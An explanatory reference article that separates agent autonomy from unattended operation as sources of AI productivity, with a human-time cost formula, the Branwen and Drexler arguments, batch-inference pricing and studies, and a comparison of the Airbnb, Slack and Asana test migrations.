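# Does unattended parallel work need AI agents, or only automation?

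## Two separate questions: who chooses the next step, and who has to be present

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Each exchange is a model call, and developers build larger systems by connecting many calls with ordinary code. An AI agent is a larger system in which the model chooses the next step, such as which file to open, which search to run, or whether the job is finished. Companies value agents partly for how much work they do, since a company can run hundreds at once, day and night, without anyone approving each step.

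A thousand model calls can run overnight with or without an agent. A programmer can write twenty lines of code that use a model to check a thousand customer reviews for complaints about delivery and save the answers to a spreadsheet by morning. AI companies sell batch services for this sort of job. Nobody has to be present while it runs, and the model doesn't decide the order of the work. So when a company credits agents with a jump in output, the reason may be that the model now chooses the steps, or just that people no longer have to be there.

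### What makes a system an agent

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, makes a distinction that many developers now use. It calls a system a workflow if code written in advance sets the path through the model calls and tools, and an agent if the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The programmer Simon Willison recommended the guide for making this distinction, complaining that most people who use the word "agents" assume everyone else shares their definition. "Workflow" is also ambiguous, because some companies use it for any series of steps, including one that an agent works out as it goes. "Fixed pipeline" is a clearer name for what Schluntz and Zhang meant.

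A fixed pipeline can branch and repeat. Suppose a shop wants its product descriptions in French. Code calls a model for a translation and counts the characters. If the text is too long for the label, the code calls the model again with the error added to the prompt. After three failures, it puts the item in a folder for a person and moves on to the next product. What the system does depends on what the model wrote, but the programmer wrote every branch and the rule for stopping before the first call. A system's control flow is the order of its steps, including its branches, repeats and the decision to stop, and in this system it is entirely in code.

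Schluntz and Zhang count some fairly elaborate designs as workflows on these grounds. A model may sort customer queries into types so that code can send each type to its own prompt. One model call may draft a literary translation and another criticise it, over repeated rounds. They also call an automatic check between steps a "gate", which is easy to confuse with an approval gate, where the system must wait for a person before it goes on.

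For doubtful cases, Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent*, an article on the AI company's site, offers a good test based on who controls the next action while the system is running. If a developer could list all the branches and stopping conditions beforehand, the system is a script. Some designs are still hard to classify. A model may draft a new plan for each task, which code then carries out exactly. Hugging Face treats that as a pipeline written by an AI, and as an agent only if the plan can change midway. Schluntz and Zhang also describe a central model that splits a task into subtasks nobody listed in advance and hands them to other models. They classify this as a workflow, though by the Hugging Face test the model has much of the control. The two kinds can also be combined, with a fixed script starting agents at set points or an agent calling a fixed pipeline as one of its tools.

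### Whether anybody has to be there

None of this settles whether a person must be present. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* somewhat conflates the two questions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and then lists as a core characteristic that the model manages the steps. That is a sensible description of a product, but it leaves no obvious place for a system that works independently while code manages the steps.

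Microsoft separates these two questions in the documentation for its agent-building software. The developer first settles whether the model or the developer should decide what happens next. Either choice allows for human approval. An agent can wait for permission before it uses a particular tool, and a workflow can stop for approval at points the developer has set.

That gives four combinations, all of them common. A bank's sign-up system that collects a form, runs a compliance check and then waits for a clerk to approve the account is an attended fixed pipeline. The thousand customer reviews went through an unattended one. A coding assistant that chooses its own commands but asks permission before running each one is an attended agent. The same assistant becomes an unattended agent if someone turns off the permission requests, gives it a bug report at six in the evening and reads its patch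 the next morning. *How I automate my own job at Hugging Face using agents* (Rogge, 2026) describes a job that uses both control flows. A nightly workflow does the repetitive work of asking researchers for their model weights and other artifacts, and autonomous agents handle the replies.

"Unattended" here means only that the run does not wait for a person between start and finish. Someone still prepares it and may well read all the output.

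Suppose an insurer processes 50 claims a day with a fixed pipeline in which a clerk approves every step. It switches to agents that run without approvals, and processes 500 a day. The comparison cannot show what caused the increase, because the insurer both let a model choose the steps and removed the approvals. To separate the two effects, it would have to run the old pipeline without approvals. If that pipeline also processes 500 claims to the same standard, letting the model choose the steps contributed nothing to the volume. If it produces 50 good decisions and 450 bad ones, letting the model choose accounts for nearly all of the gain. The effects are even harder to separate when a worker moves from a chat window to an agent, because in a chat the person both chooses every step and has to be present for it.

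A fair objection to separating the two factors is that the person at each step often does two jobs, approving the last step and working out the next one. When nobody can write the next step down in advance, removing the person means something else must choose it, and an agent may be the only option. In such work, the gain from the person's absence depends on agency, so it can't be divided cleanly between the two factors. A full comparison therefore needs all four combinations, not just the missing one. The argument also depends on an empirical question, which is how much valuable work has steps that a developer can write down beforehand. Schluntz and Zhang recommend agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path. For other problems, they advise the simplest design that works, which is often a single well-prepared model call.

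### Counting the human time

The following accounting is this reference's own. Let *H* be all the human time that a job takes:

*H* = *D* + *n*(*g* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

*D* is the time people spend on setup (code, prompts, rules and tests) before or between runs. The job has *n* items. Each item takes *g* minutes at approval gates and *v* minutes of review at the end. A share *p* of the items succeed, and each failure takes *r* minutes to repair.

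A second rule is that a run takes at least as long as its machine time, and at least as long as the human time needed during the run divided by the number of people available.

If 1,000 items each need 10 minutes of machine time and the system can work on 100 at once, the machine work takes 1,000 × 10 ÷ 100 = 100 minutes. If each item also needs six minutes of approvals, the approvals add up to 6,000 minutes of human time, so a run with one approver takes at least 100 hours. Keeping pace with the machines would take 60 people approving without a break. In practice the delays are longer, because an approval that takes ten seconds at noon can hold an item for eight hours if it comes up at midnight.

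Suppose the approvals are removed, but a person still reviews every result for one minute, and 5% of items fail and take 30 minutes each to fix. Review takes 1,000 minutes and repair 1,500, or about 42 hours together. The machines finish in under two hours, and one person is then busy for a week. The run alone is sixty times faster, but the person's hours, excluding setup, fall from about 142 to about 42.

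Removing the gates changes *g* whether code or a model directs the steps. Using an agent can change only the other quantities, *D*, *p*, *v* and *r*. A stuck agent's request for help counts here as repair, since a pipeline can also set a failed item aside for a person. These other quantities can matter a great deal, as a few variations on the example show.

| 1,000 items, setup left out | Human time |
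|---|---|
| Approvals, 95% of items succeed | 142 hours |
| No approvals, 95% succeed | 42 hours |
| No approvals, 99% succeed | 22 hours |
| No approvals, 70% succeed | 167 hours |

Removing an approval gate that takes *g* minutes per item saves as much human time as raising the success rate by *g*/*r*, where *r* is the minutes a person spends on each failure. In this example that is 20 percentage points, so an unattended system that succeeds 70% of the time takes more human time than an attended one that succeeds 95% of the time. If a fixed pipeline already succeeds on 95% of items, an agent can add at most 5 points, so removing the gate saves more time. If the pipeline succeeds on 60%, an agent that reaches 95% adds 35 points, which saves more time than removing every approval.

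Setup time, unlike approval time, does not grow with the number of items. Suppose an agent takes two hours to prepare and a pipeline takes forty. The 38 hours saved equal the time needed to approve 380 items. Avoiding the programming would be nearly the whole benefit of using an agent on a job of ten items, but would barely matter on a job of a hundred thousand. Part of the appeal of agents may well be that they make small, one-off jobs worth automating.

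*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) similarly counts setup, prompting, waiting for output, monitoring, review and correction as part of the time an expert spends working with AI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations and estimated the savings if an expert reviews the model's output and does the task by hand when the output is not good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI announced that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, while GDPval's own figure for GPT-5 was between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert had checked the output and redone the failures. Lijo also proves that, however accurate the model, the speed-up on a task cannot exceed the time it takes unaided divided by the time spent specifying, waiting and checking. For GPT-5 on GDPval, review alone limits the speed-up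 to 3.6 times. A person who launches a thousand items and goes home spends almost no time waiting for the model, but checking is harder to avoid.

The formula above simplifies in at least two ways. It treats its terms as independent, but a person at a gate may raise *p* by catching a mistake early or lower it by introducing one. It also assumes that review finds every failure. Lijo's model drops this second assumption. In that model, a worker who trusts the AI too much spends less time checking and lets more errors through. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI model review AI-written briefs and told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did. Compared with when it had the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs in which a wrong figure got through rose from zero to 22.5%. A fall in *v* is therefore worth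 little unless somebody also counts the errors that review misses.

### Branwen and Drexler

The argument over whether AI needs agency is older than agents built on language models. One proposal for making advanced AI safe was to build only "tools", which answer questions much as Google Maps suggests a route, and to have people approve and carry out every action. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against this proposal on the grounds that agents will be more intelligent and more economically valuable than tools.

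The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process that hasn't been sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the rest can make the system more than twice as fast. As the machine gets faster, the human accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay. Branwen adds that people can also become a source of error. In "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and the human role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

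This is a strong case for removing people from the loop, but not, by itself, for using agents in Anthropic's sense. A trading program that follows rules a programmer fixed in advance gains just as much from running without an overseer. Branwen's "tool" takes no actions and also needs a human present, so comparing tools with agents changes both factors at once, as the insurer's comparison does.

The half about intelligence bears more directly on control flow. Branwen argues that a system does better if it can choose what to compute, which data to look at and when to stop. A clinical trial that can end early often needs a fraction of the patients that a fixed-sample trial needs. On a toy learning problem, a program that picks which examples to have labelled can reach an error rate of ε with on the order of log(1/ε) examples, compared with 1/ε if the examples are random. Branwen also gives what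 the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool. Branwen notes that this requires the agent to have enough experience to learn when acting does not help. Branwen also acknowledges drawbacks, including harder implementation and sometimes much more computation in training.

Many of the examples concern choices inside a single model, such as attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. A fixed pipeline that calls such a model also benefits from attention on every call. Other examples show that adapting to results beats ignoring them, but ordinary code can adapt to results too. A trial with an early-stopping rule, for example, follows a procedure somebody wrote beforehand. This leaves a narrower claim, that a model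 will often adapt better than rules a developer could write in reasonable time. That claim may be right, but the trivial proof does not establish it for a particular agent, which may fail to follow a good fixed procedure even where one exists. Schluntz and Zhang also warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) sees little need for all-purpose agents. He argues that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service requires every ability. Meeting general demand does require a way to develop new services, but AI systems built for specific development tasks, such as design, testing and upgrading, can do that work. A collection of bounded services that includes developing new ones could then be as general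 as any single agent. Drexler thinks it would also be easier to inspect, since developers could test components separately and use independent systems to check each other's work.

Drexler's argument is directed at a self-modifying agent with general intelligence and open-ended goals. He counts bounded agents as services, which would include a coding agent that fixes one bug and stops. He also concedes that there is no clear boundary between services and agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent nobody intended. So although the report makes a plausible case that broad capability does not have to come from one system that directs everything, it does not show that fixed pipelines can do whatever today's agents do.

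Drexler and Branwen disagree less about human presence than their titles suggest. Drexler separates three roles for people in AI research. Participation means acting inside the process, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for danger in order to step in; neither has to slow the process. In the terms used above, participation is *g*, while guidance falls mostly under *D* and *v*. Drexler also accepts that competition will favour direct machine control where speed decides the outcome, and both writers give financial trading as an example. For slower strategic decisions, Drexler expects people to keep their authority, because a system able to make an excellent decision can suggest excellent options instead.

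Branwen and Drexler disagree about the remaining terms. Branwen expects agents to get better results with "less manual design, less post-processing", which amounts to a higher *p* and a lower *D*, *v* and *r*. Drexler expects structured services to match those results, and expects *D* to fall for them too as AI takes over building them. Amdahl's law is consistent with both positions, so a test has to hold the human role constant and change only who directs the steps.

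### What depends on the answer for safety

If most of the gain credited to agents comes from people no longer having to attend each step, a company can get most of that gain from a fixed pipeline. Somebody can read the pipeline's code and list which tools it may call and in what order. An agent with the same tools can combine them in orders nobody foresaw, and Schluntz and Zhang say that its users need some trust in its decisions. If a pipeline does keep most of the gain, regulators or cautious managers could ask for this safer design while losing little output.

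If the gain from unattended parallel work comes from agency, being cautious about agents means giving up some of that gain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The autonomy premium, the extra output that agents deliver over designs with fixed steps, is a rough measure of the strength of that commercial pressure.

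A fixed pipeline doesn't protect against the risks of running unattended, though. When nobody is watching, a bad rule can spoil a thousand items as easily as one. Branwen mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated system used no language model to choose trades, yet lost money faster than staff could work out what was wrong. Approval gates guard against that sort of accident whether fixed rules or an agent chooses the next step, and a company that removes them needs some other way to notice trouble and stop the run.

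## Batch inference: many independent model calls in one job

Batch inference means sending many independent model requests as one job and collecting the answers later. The thousand customer reviews in the previous section were a small example. The control flow is very simple because the job ends once every request has been answered.

### How a job runs

Suppose a newspaper wants to sort 100,000 old articles by subject. A programmer writes a short script that turns each article into a request containing the article, instructions and the name of a model. Each request goes on its own line of a text file, with an ID. The programmer uploads the file and can then leave the job unattended.

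According to OpenAI's *Batch API* documentation, the service first checks the file's format, then runs the requests as capacity allows while the script periodically checks the job's status. When the job ends, the script downloads a results file with one answer per line and a second file listing any failures. Each request needs an ID because the answers may come back in a different order.

Google Cloud retries failed requests automatically. OpenAI lists them by ID so the customer's code can resend them, and Anthropic's *Batch processing* guide advises customers to write their own retry code. One failed request doesn't affect the others. If a job runs out of time, the customer keeps and pays for the finished answers and can put the unfinished requests into a new job.

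| Service | Requests per job | Input file | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100,000 | 256 MB | 24 hours |
| OpenAI | 50,000 | 200 MB | 24 hours |
| Google Cloud | 200,000 | 1 GB | up to 72 hours in the queue, then 24 hours running |

These are maximums, and Anthropic reports that most of its batches finish within an hour. The limits have also grown since Anthropic launched the service in October 2024, when a batch could hold 10,000 requests (*Introducing the Message Batches API*). File size can matter more than the number of requests. A 600-word article with instructions takes up about 4 kilobytes, so the newspaper would need at least two Anthropic batches, which can run at the same time.

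A batch can contain agents, though. Anthropic lets batched requests use tools such as web search and code execution, and the model can go through several rounds of tool use before it answers, so a file of a thousand such requests could amount to a thousand small agents. The relevant case here is the simpler one, a request without tools, where the model reads one prompt and writes one answer.

### What the discount pays for

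Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose each article is 800 tokens long, the instructions add 200, and the answer takes 50. Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives batch prices for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model meant for jobs like classification, of $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens. The whole job then costs $6.25:

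- Input: 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million tokens, or $5.00
- Output: 100,000 × 50 = 5 million tokens, or $1.25

OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna has the same batch prices. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most expensive current model, the job would cost $500. Models that reason before they answer write more tokens, and this reasoning can cost more than the rest of the job. A thousand extra output tokens per article would add $25 to the Haiku bill.

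Without the batch service, the Haiku job would cost $12.50. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge half their standard price for batches in exchange for choosing when to do the work. Google Cloud runs batch jobs on a shared pool of machines and makes them queue when other customers are busy. OpenAI's prices also vary with speed. Its *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at half the standard price in a batch or through a slower service called Flex, and at double the standard price in Fast mode. The model is the same at every price, and a wrong label costs as much as a right one, so the discount is not evidence about the value of the answers.

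The discount can also distort cost comparisons between batches and agents. Anthropic does not offer it for the agents it hosts because it considers their sessions "stateful and interactive". If a company replaces a hosted agent with a batch that uses the same model and number of tokens, its token bill halves only because it has agreed to wait for the results.

If the newspaper pays full price, another $6.25, it can have its answers within the hour. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page lists standard limits for Haiku 5.5 of between 2 million and 10 million input tokens a minute, depending on the customer's usage tier. At those rates, 100 million tokens take between 10 and 50 minutes, and the job still needs no agent and nobody watching.

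### Labelling data in bulk

*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (Morin and Marttinen Larsson, 2025) used GPT-5 to study how American writers since the 1820s have chosen between "consider him intelligent", "consider him to be intelligent" and "consider him as intelligent". The model first picked out the lines where "consider" expresses a judgement, then identified which form each one used. The two rounds together covered 143,933 lines, took less than 60 hours and cost about $104. Accuracy was above 98% in both.

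Before the run, the two linguists wrote detailed prompts and tested them on random samples. The model then classified everything without their intervention, and afterwards they checked further samples from every decade and genre. They estimate that labelling the lines by hand, at ten seconds each, would take a person at least 400 hours. The 60 hours are machine time, so those 400 hours should be compared with however long the linguists spent on the prompts and checks.

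In an earlier version of the same project, the linguists worked in a chat window with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and corrected it as it went along. The model classified just over 90% of 102 test lines correctly. The later version removed the person from the classification without adding an agent, and it was more accurate. It also used a newer model and a redesigned prompt, so removing the person may not have caused the improvement, but constant supervision was clearly not necessary for high accuracy.

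At 98% accuracy, nearly 2,900 labels could still be wrong, but nobody has to find them for this kind of research. A linguist who wants to know how usage changed needs a good estimate of the error rate, which a random sample can provide. If 90% of a random sample of 500 labels are right, accuracy across the whole collection is probably within three points of 90%, whether it holds ten thousand items or a million. The amount of human checking can therefore stay almost constant as the job grows, whereas the human-time formula in the previous section assumed a review of every item.

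However, the errors must be harmless on average. If a model misread old-fashioned English more often than modern English, its mistakes could look like a change in the language, which is a good reason to sample each decade separately. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) warn more generally in *GPT as a Measurement Tool* that errors in model-made labels can bias statistical results unless researchers measure and correct for them.

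Their own test is much broader. They compared GPT models with human labels on more than 1,000 tasks across a range of topics and found the models "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators". OpenAI supported the research and two of the three authors worked there at the time, which is a reason to want replications, though the human labels came from existing research. They estimate that rating 100,000 church sermons on ten attributes would cost between $43 and $1,083, depending on the model, compared with about $700,000 for people paid $15 an hour. Their software, GABRIEL, runs hundreds of calls at once and processes tens of thousands of texts in minutes. According to OpenAI's *GABRIEL* page, it also handles retries and saves progress, all of which ordinary code can do.

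Accuracy can be much lower on other material. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026) tested a model that filled in forms from doctors' notes in radiation oncology. Its entries matched the hospital's routine data about 84% of the time. Some of the mismatches may have been errors in the hospital's data, since a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine test data was wrong. When each result matters on its own, as each patient's form does, somebody may have to check all of them, which would reduce the saving.

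One large study used models partly to keep people from reading the data. For a 2025 working paper on ChatGPT use, researchers removed personal details from about 1.1 million conversations and had models sort them, so that no member of the team ever read a user's messages, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard. This protected privacy but made the labels harder to check. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical commentary on the paper, objects that the researchers validated the labels on only 149 conversations from another collection, and that the human annotators often disagreed with each other. The small sample is less of a problem than it seems, for the statistical reason above. But conversations from another collection may differ from the ones in the study, and a larger sample of them would not fix that.

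### What a single batch cannot do

Customers must prepare all the requests before the job starts, and Anthropic does not let them change a batch after submitting it. If one of the newspaper's articles mentions a court case, the model cannot look up the verdict, because nobody put that request in the file.

The model handles each request without access to its answers to the others, so when asked to name the subject of each article, it may write "football" for one match report and "soccer" for the next. Without tools, it also can't test anything. It can write a program, for example, but can't check whether the program runs.

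A single request can still involve a lot of work. Anthropic allows answers of up to 300,000 tokens in a batch, and a single answer can take more than an hour to write. A mathematics problem that needs long thought but no outside information fits into one request.

Putting several items in one prompt partly removes the isolation between them, though people usually do it to save money. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) calculate that coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls if each call covers one text and one variable, but only 4,000 if each covers 25 texts and all four variables. They tested eight models on 3,962 expert-coded tweets. With up to 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets. The saving of over 80% comes largely from not repeating the instructions,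 so it depends on the texts being short. For the newspaper, whose instructions make up a fifth of each request, putting 25 articles in each prompt would save about 19% of the input cost.

### Running one batch after another

Running code between batches removes some of these limits. The newspaper could run one batch that suggests a subject for every article, have a script merge the suggestions into a single list, and run a second batch that assigns each article a subject from the list. Each request in the second batch depends on answers from the whole collection, so it can't be written until the first batch finishes. Code can also run programs that a model has written and put the error messages into the next batch's prompts. The system is then trying things out in an environment, but the programmer still decides when and how often it does so.

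*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers use human judges to evaluate AI-written text, used a simple version of this. A model answered a fixed list of questions about each research paper, and code checked that each answer was of the right type, such as a number when the question asked for one. If the check failed, the code reran the questions up to two more times. This check would not catch a wrong number, so the researchers also compared the model's answers with human annotations of 125 papers and reported results only for questions on which the model was more than 75% accurate.

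Each extra round adds a wait. A five-round job will often take under five hours at Anthropic, but it could take five days if every batch used its full 24 hours. On Google Cloud, a batch can queue for up to 72 hours before its 24 hours of running, so the worst case for five rounds is 20 days. Later rounds also tend to be small. If 3% of the newspaper's answers fail a format check each time, the second round has 3,000 requests and the third has 90. Google advises against jobs of fewer than 1,000 requests, because fixed overheads take up most of the running time.

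A system that needed 50 rounds, as an agent working through a difficult bug might, would take about two days even at an hour per round. The delay comes from the discounted service, not from fixed control flow. The same script can send its calls at the standard price and start each item's next step as soon as the previous answer arrives, but it cannot take a step that the programmer did not provide for.

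Batch inference shows that work can run unattended and in parallel without agents. It is poor evidence of how much of the work now given to agents could run this way, because the researchers in these studies picked tasks that suited it. They could label each item more or less on its own and say in advance what a correct label would look like. Software is less suited to batch inference, since a change to one file can break another and the error may only appear when somebody runs the code.

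## The same software migration done by a pipeline and by agents

Airbnb, Slack and Asana each had thousands of software tests to move from one testing library to another. Airbnb and Slack used fixed pipelines, and both finished in 2024. Asana used agents in 2026. Public accounts of the same job done both ways are rare, and these three give enough detail for a rough comparison.

All three companies build their websites with React, a toolkit for assembling pages from components such as buttons and forms. They had tested those components with a library called Enzyme, which does not support newer versions of React, so they had to rewrite the tests to use React Testing Library. The new tests had to catch the same faults as the old ones.

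A program can't simply swap old commands for new ones, because the two libraries check different things. An Enzyme test can look inside a component and check details such as whether a hidden variable called "loading" is true. A React Testing Library test looks for what a user would find on the page. Testing Library's official guide, *Migrate from Enzyme*, warns that the two libraries' features don't map one-to-one. Some tests, such as one that reads a heading's text, change very little. Engineers at the software company Sentry did this migration by hand. Some of their tests checked a loading state that never appeared on the page, and nobody could convert those without changing the product. Even in easier cases, whoever converts a test needs to know what the component puts on the screen, and that information is usually in another file.

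Converting tests by hand is slow. Sentry took 16 months to convert 4,937 tests, with 17 engineers contributing between other duties. HubSpot took two and a half years to convert 76,000.

### Airbnb's retry loop

Airbnb's pipeline took each test file through a fixed series of checks and could process hundreds of files at once. According to InfoQ's *How Airbnb Used LLMs to Accelerate Test Migration* (2025), a language model first rewrote the file for the new library. Jest then ran the tests, a linter looked for bad style and likely mistakes, and finally the TypeScript compiler checked that each piece of code received the kind of data it expected. A file moved on only when it had passed the current check.

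A file that failed went into a retry loop like the one for the French product descriptions, and each new prompt included the error messages and the latest version of the file. The engineers had tried to improve results with better prompts, but Airbnb's Charles Covey-Brandt writes in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* that the most effective method was "brute force", which meant trying again. Most of the simple and medium files passed within ten attempts.

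Harder files needed more background in the prompt. By the end, prompts were 40,000 to 100,000 tokens long and drew on up to 50 related files. Each prompt contained the component's code, tests from the same directory, hand-written examples of good conversions and a list of common solutions. Covey-Brandt credits most of the improvement to picking the right related files. The engineers wrote code to pick those files rather than leaving the choice to the model.

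The first full run converted 75% of nearly 3,500 files in four hours, leaving about 900. For the next four days the team ran all the failures, picked five to ten files that shared a problem, changed the prompts or scripts until those files passed, and ran everything again. That brought the total to 97%, though the pipeline had retried many of the difficult files 50 to 100 times. Engineers finished the last files, just under 100, by hand in another week, starting from the model's failed attempts. The project took six weeks, compared with an estimated year and a half of engineering time by hand.

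Airbnb's pipeline ran unattended for hours at a time, but during those four days it needed people's judgment to get from 75% to 97%. Code directed every run. Between runs, people read errors, guessed at causes and chose what to try next, which is roughly what a coding agent does for itself. The control flow was therefore less fixed than it looks in the pipeline's diagram.

### Slack's earlier attempt

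Slack's engineers first wrote conventional code, with rules that parsed a test into a tree of its grammatical parts and replaced known patterns with new ones. But Slack's tests used 65 different Enzyme methods, each with its own variations, and each rule had access only to the file it was changing. According to Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats*, the rules alone converted 45% of the code in a selected set of files. Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, converted between 40% and 60% by itself.

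Combining the rules with the model worked better and converted 80% of the content correctly. The rules converted whatever they could handle reliably and left comments on the rest. The pipeline also ran each old test, recorded the page it produced, and gave the model that page along with the partly converted file.

That figure comes from nine files that Slack chose to cover easy, medium and hard cases. InfoQ's *Slack Combines ASTs with Large Language Models* (2024) mistakenly applied it in the headline to all 15,000 of Slack's tests. On a larger set of 338 files with about 2,300 tests, only about 500 tests ran and passed after conversion. Slack reports this as a 22% saving in developer time, but 22% is 500 divided by 2,300. That calculation assumes each passing test saved all the time a manual conversion would have taken, even though a person still had to check the code before merging it.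 It also leaves out tests that were nearly right, so the true saving could be higher or lower.

A low success rate, rather than speed, held Slack's migration back. ZenML's *AI-Powered Hybrid Approach for Large-Scale Test Migration*, a software vendor's summary of a talk by a Slack engineer, reports that files were processed one at a time, at two to four minutes each. At nearly seven tests a file, Slack's 15,000 tests would have taken about five days of continuous running. But only 16% of files came out with every test passing. Slack allowed the model one round of corrections because model calls were expensive at the time, and its engineers estimated that further rounds would have added only 10 to 20%.

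Airbnb fully converted 75% of its files in a single run, using newer models, much longer prompts and ten attempts instead of two. Both systems were fixed pipelines, so a fixed pipeline's success rate can vary more than fourfold with the model and the quality of the engineering. A difference in results between one pipeline and one agent may therefore reflect those factors as well as the choice of design.

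### Asana's agents

In 2026, Asana had a little over 3,000 files left to convert and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) prints the five-sentence prompt in full. Asana told the agent to convert every Enzyme file in a given directory, follow the codebase's existing practices, test its changes with a particular command, and favour easy files first. It did not specify which related files to read, how many times to retry or when to give up on a file.

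Up to four agents ran at once, day and night, on a computer that the engineers kept awake. OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) adds that each agent worked in a separate copy of the code, and that an engineer checked progress twice a day and reviewed every proposed change. The agents did not have to wait for these reviews, so they ran unattended, with review afterwards. The project took about a week and a half of engineering time over two calendar weeks, and cost $11,000 for model use and $1,000 for other computing.

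The engineers also tried dividing the work into tickets, having the agent keep running notes, asking it to start subagents (further agents that each take part of the job), and writing a much more detailed prompt about the new library. Asana reports that "almost all of it made things worse" but gives no figures. The model still chose its own steps in every variant, so these results don't show that agents do better than a fixed pipeline. Asana does not mention trying one in 2026.

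As their prompts grew, Airbnb's results improved and Asana's got worse, probably because Asana's agents could look things up. Airbnb's model had only what the script included in its prompt, so a missing file could make the task impossible. Asana's agents could open the component, find a good example nearby and run the tests, and a long list of instructions added little to that. But letting the agents choose what to read also exposed them to bad advice. Some of Asana's recent internal documents still recommended Enzyme, and the agents followed them. A person picking examples by hand would probably have left those documents out.

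### Speed against setup work

The first run of Airbnb's pipeline converted 75% of 3,500 files in four hours, or about 650 an hour. Asana's agents converted 3,000 files in 14 days, an average of about nine an hour, counting all 24 hours of each day. The pipeline was therefore about seventy times faster at its peak.

| | Airbnb, fixed pipeline | Asana, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Files to convert | nearly 3,500 | over 3,000 |
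| Running at once | hundreds of files | up to four agents |
| Files per hour, first run (calculated) | about 650 | not reported |
| Files per hour, whole project (calculated) | about 3.5 | about 9 |
| Setup work | step sequence, retry loop, code to select related files, prompts, progress tracking | five-sentence prompt, plus trials of other setups |
| Review and repair | four days of tuning, one week of manual fixes; review time not reported | checks twice a day, review of every change, help with slow tools |
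| Engineering time | six weeks | one and a half weeks |

Nearly all of the difference in peak speed comes from the number of files in progress at once. Airbnb says only that it ran "hundreds". If it ran 300, it finished about 2.2 files an hour for each file in progress, which is about the same rate as each of Asana's four agents. The true number may have been as low as 100 or as high as 900, but nothing here suggests that a pipeline finishes a single file much faster than an agent does.

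Asana could presumably have run more than four agents, but its slowest step was its own tooling, including a linter that sometimes took over ten minutes, and all the agents' output had to be reviewed. Airbnb could more easily run many tasks in parallel because its engineers had already split the job into separate files, each with a definite end point. A script can split up a job for agents in the same way, as in Bun's change of programming language, where a fixed script runs the agents.

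The peak rate also mattered very little to either company. Four hours is less than half a percent of six weeks, so by Amdahl's law again, even an infinitely fast first run would not have changed Airbnb's finishing date. During the four days of tuning, the pipeline migrated about 770 more files, or about eight an hour, which is close to Asana's average. If the manual fixes took a week and the tuning took four days, about four of the six weeks remain, and building and testing the pipeline probably took up most of that time.

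The time spent building the pipeline is *D*, the setup time in the human-time formula from the first section. Asana's agents appear to have saved most of it. The rest of the human work was about the same per file. Airbnb's tuning and manual fixes took nine working days, or 72 hours, which is about 1.2 minutes for each of its 3,500 files. Asana's week and a half is 60 hours, which is also 1.2 minutes for each of its 3,000 files. These estimates assume that one engineer worked full time at each company, and Airbnb gives no figure for review, so the match is partly luck. They still suggest that the agents' main advantage was in reducing setup time.

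Four weeks spent building the pipeline comes to 160 hours, or less than three minutes a file at Airbnb's scale. For a company with 200 files, it would be 48 minutes a file, about what Airbnb expected to spend converting one by hand, so the pipeline would hardly be worth building. For HubSpot's 76,000 tests, it would be less than eight seconds a test.

Asana's 1.2 minutes a file is very little time if an engineer reviewed every change. A typical test file at Slack or Sentry holds six or seven tests. If Asana's files are similar, the engineer had about ten seconds per test, including time spent writing prompts, trying other setups and dealing with slow tools. Either the review was light, or colleagues did some of it and their time isn't in the total.

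### The $6 million estimate

OpenAI's headline compares the $12,000 with a manual cost of about $6 million, but the $12,000 leaves out the engineer's time. Asana puts the full cost of a senior engineer at about $400,000 a year, so a week and a half adds about $11,500. The migration therefore cost roughly twice the headline figure, which is still far less than $6 million.

The $6 million figure is much less reliable, and Asana has explained it in different ways. A copy of the post on Asana's Dutch site, *We zijn in 2 weken van Enzyme overgestapt* (2026), bases it on three engineers working for five years. In the current English version, it instead covers a wider job that includes improving test coverage and repairing poor tests. OpenAI calls it the estimate for "the previous staffing plan".

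Gergely Orosz, who writes *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, thought the number looked inflated and asked Dan Ubilla, who leads the responsible group at Asana. Ubilla said five years was how long the migration would probably have taken as a low-priority job, not five years of continuous work by a team. The $6 million came from multiplying a generous guess at the time needed per file by the number of files, then adding some for removing the old library. Orosz points out that this calculation ignores how engineers get faster with practice.

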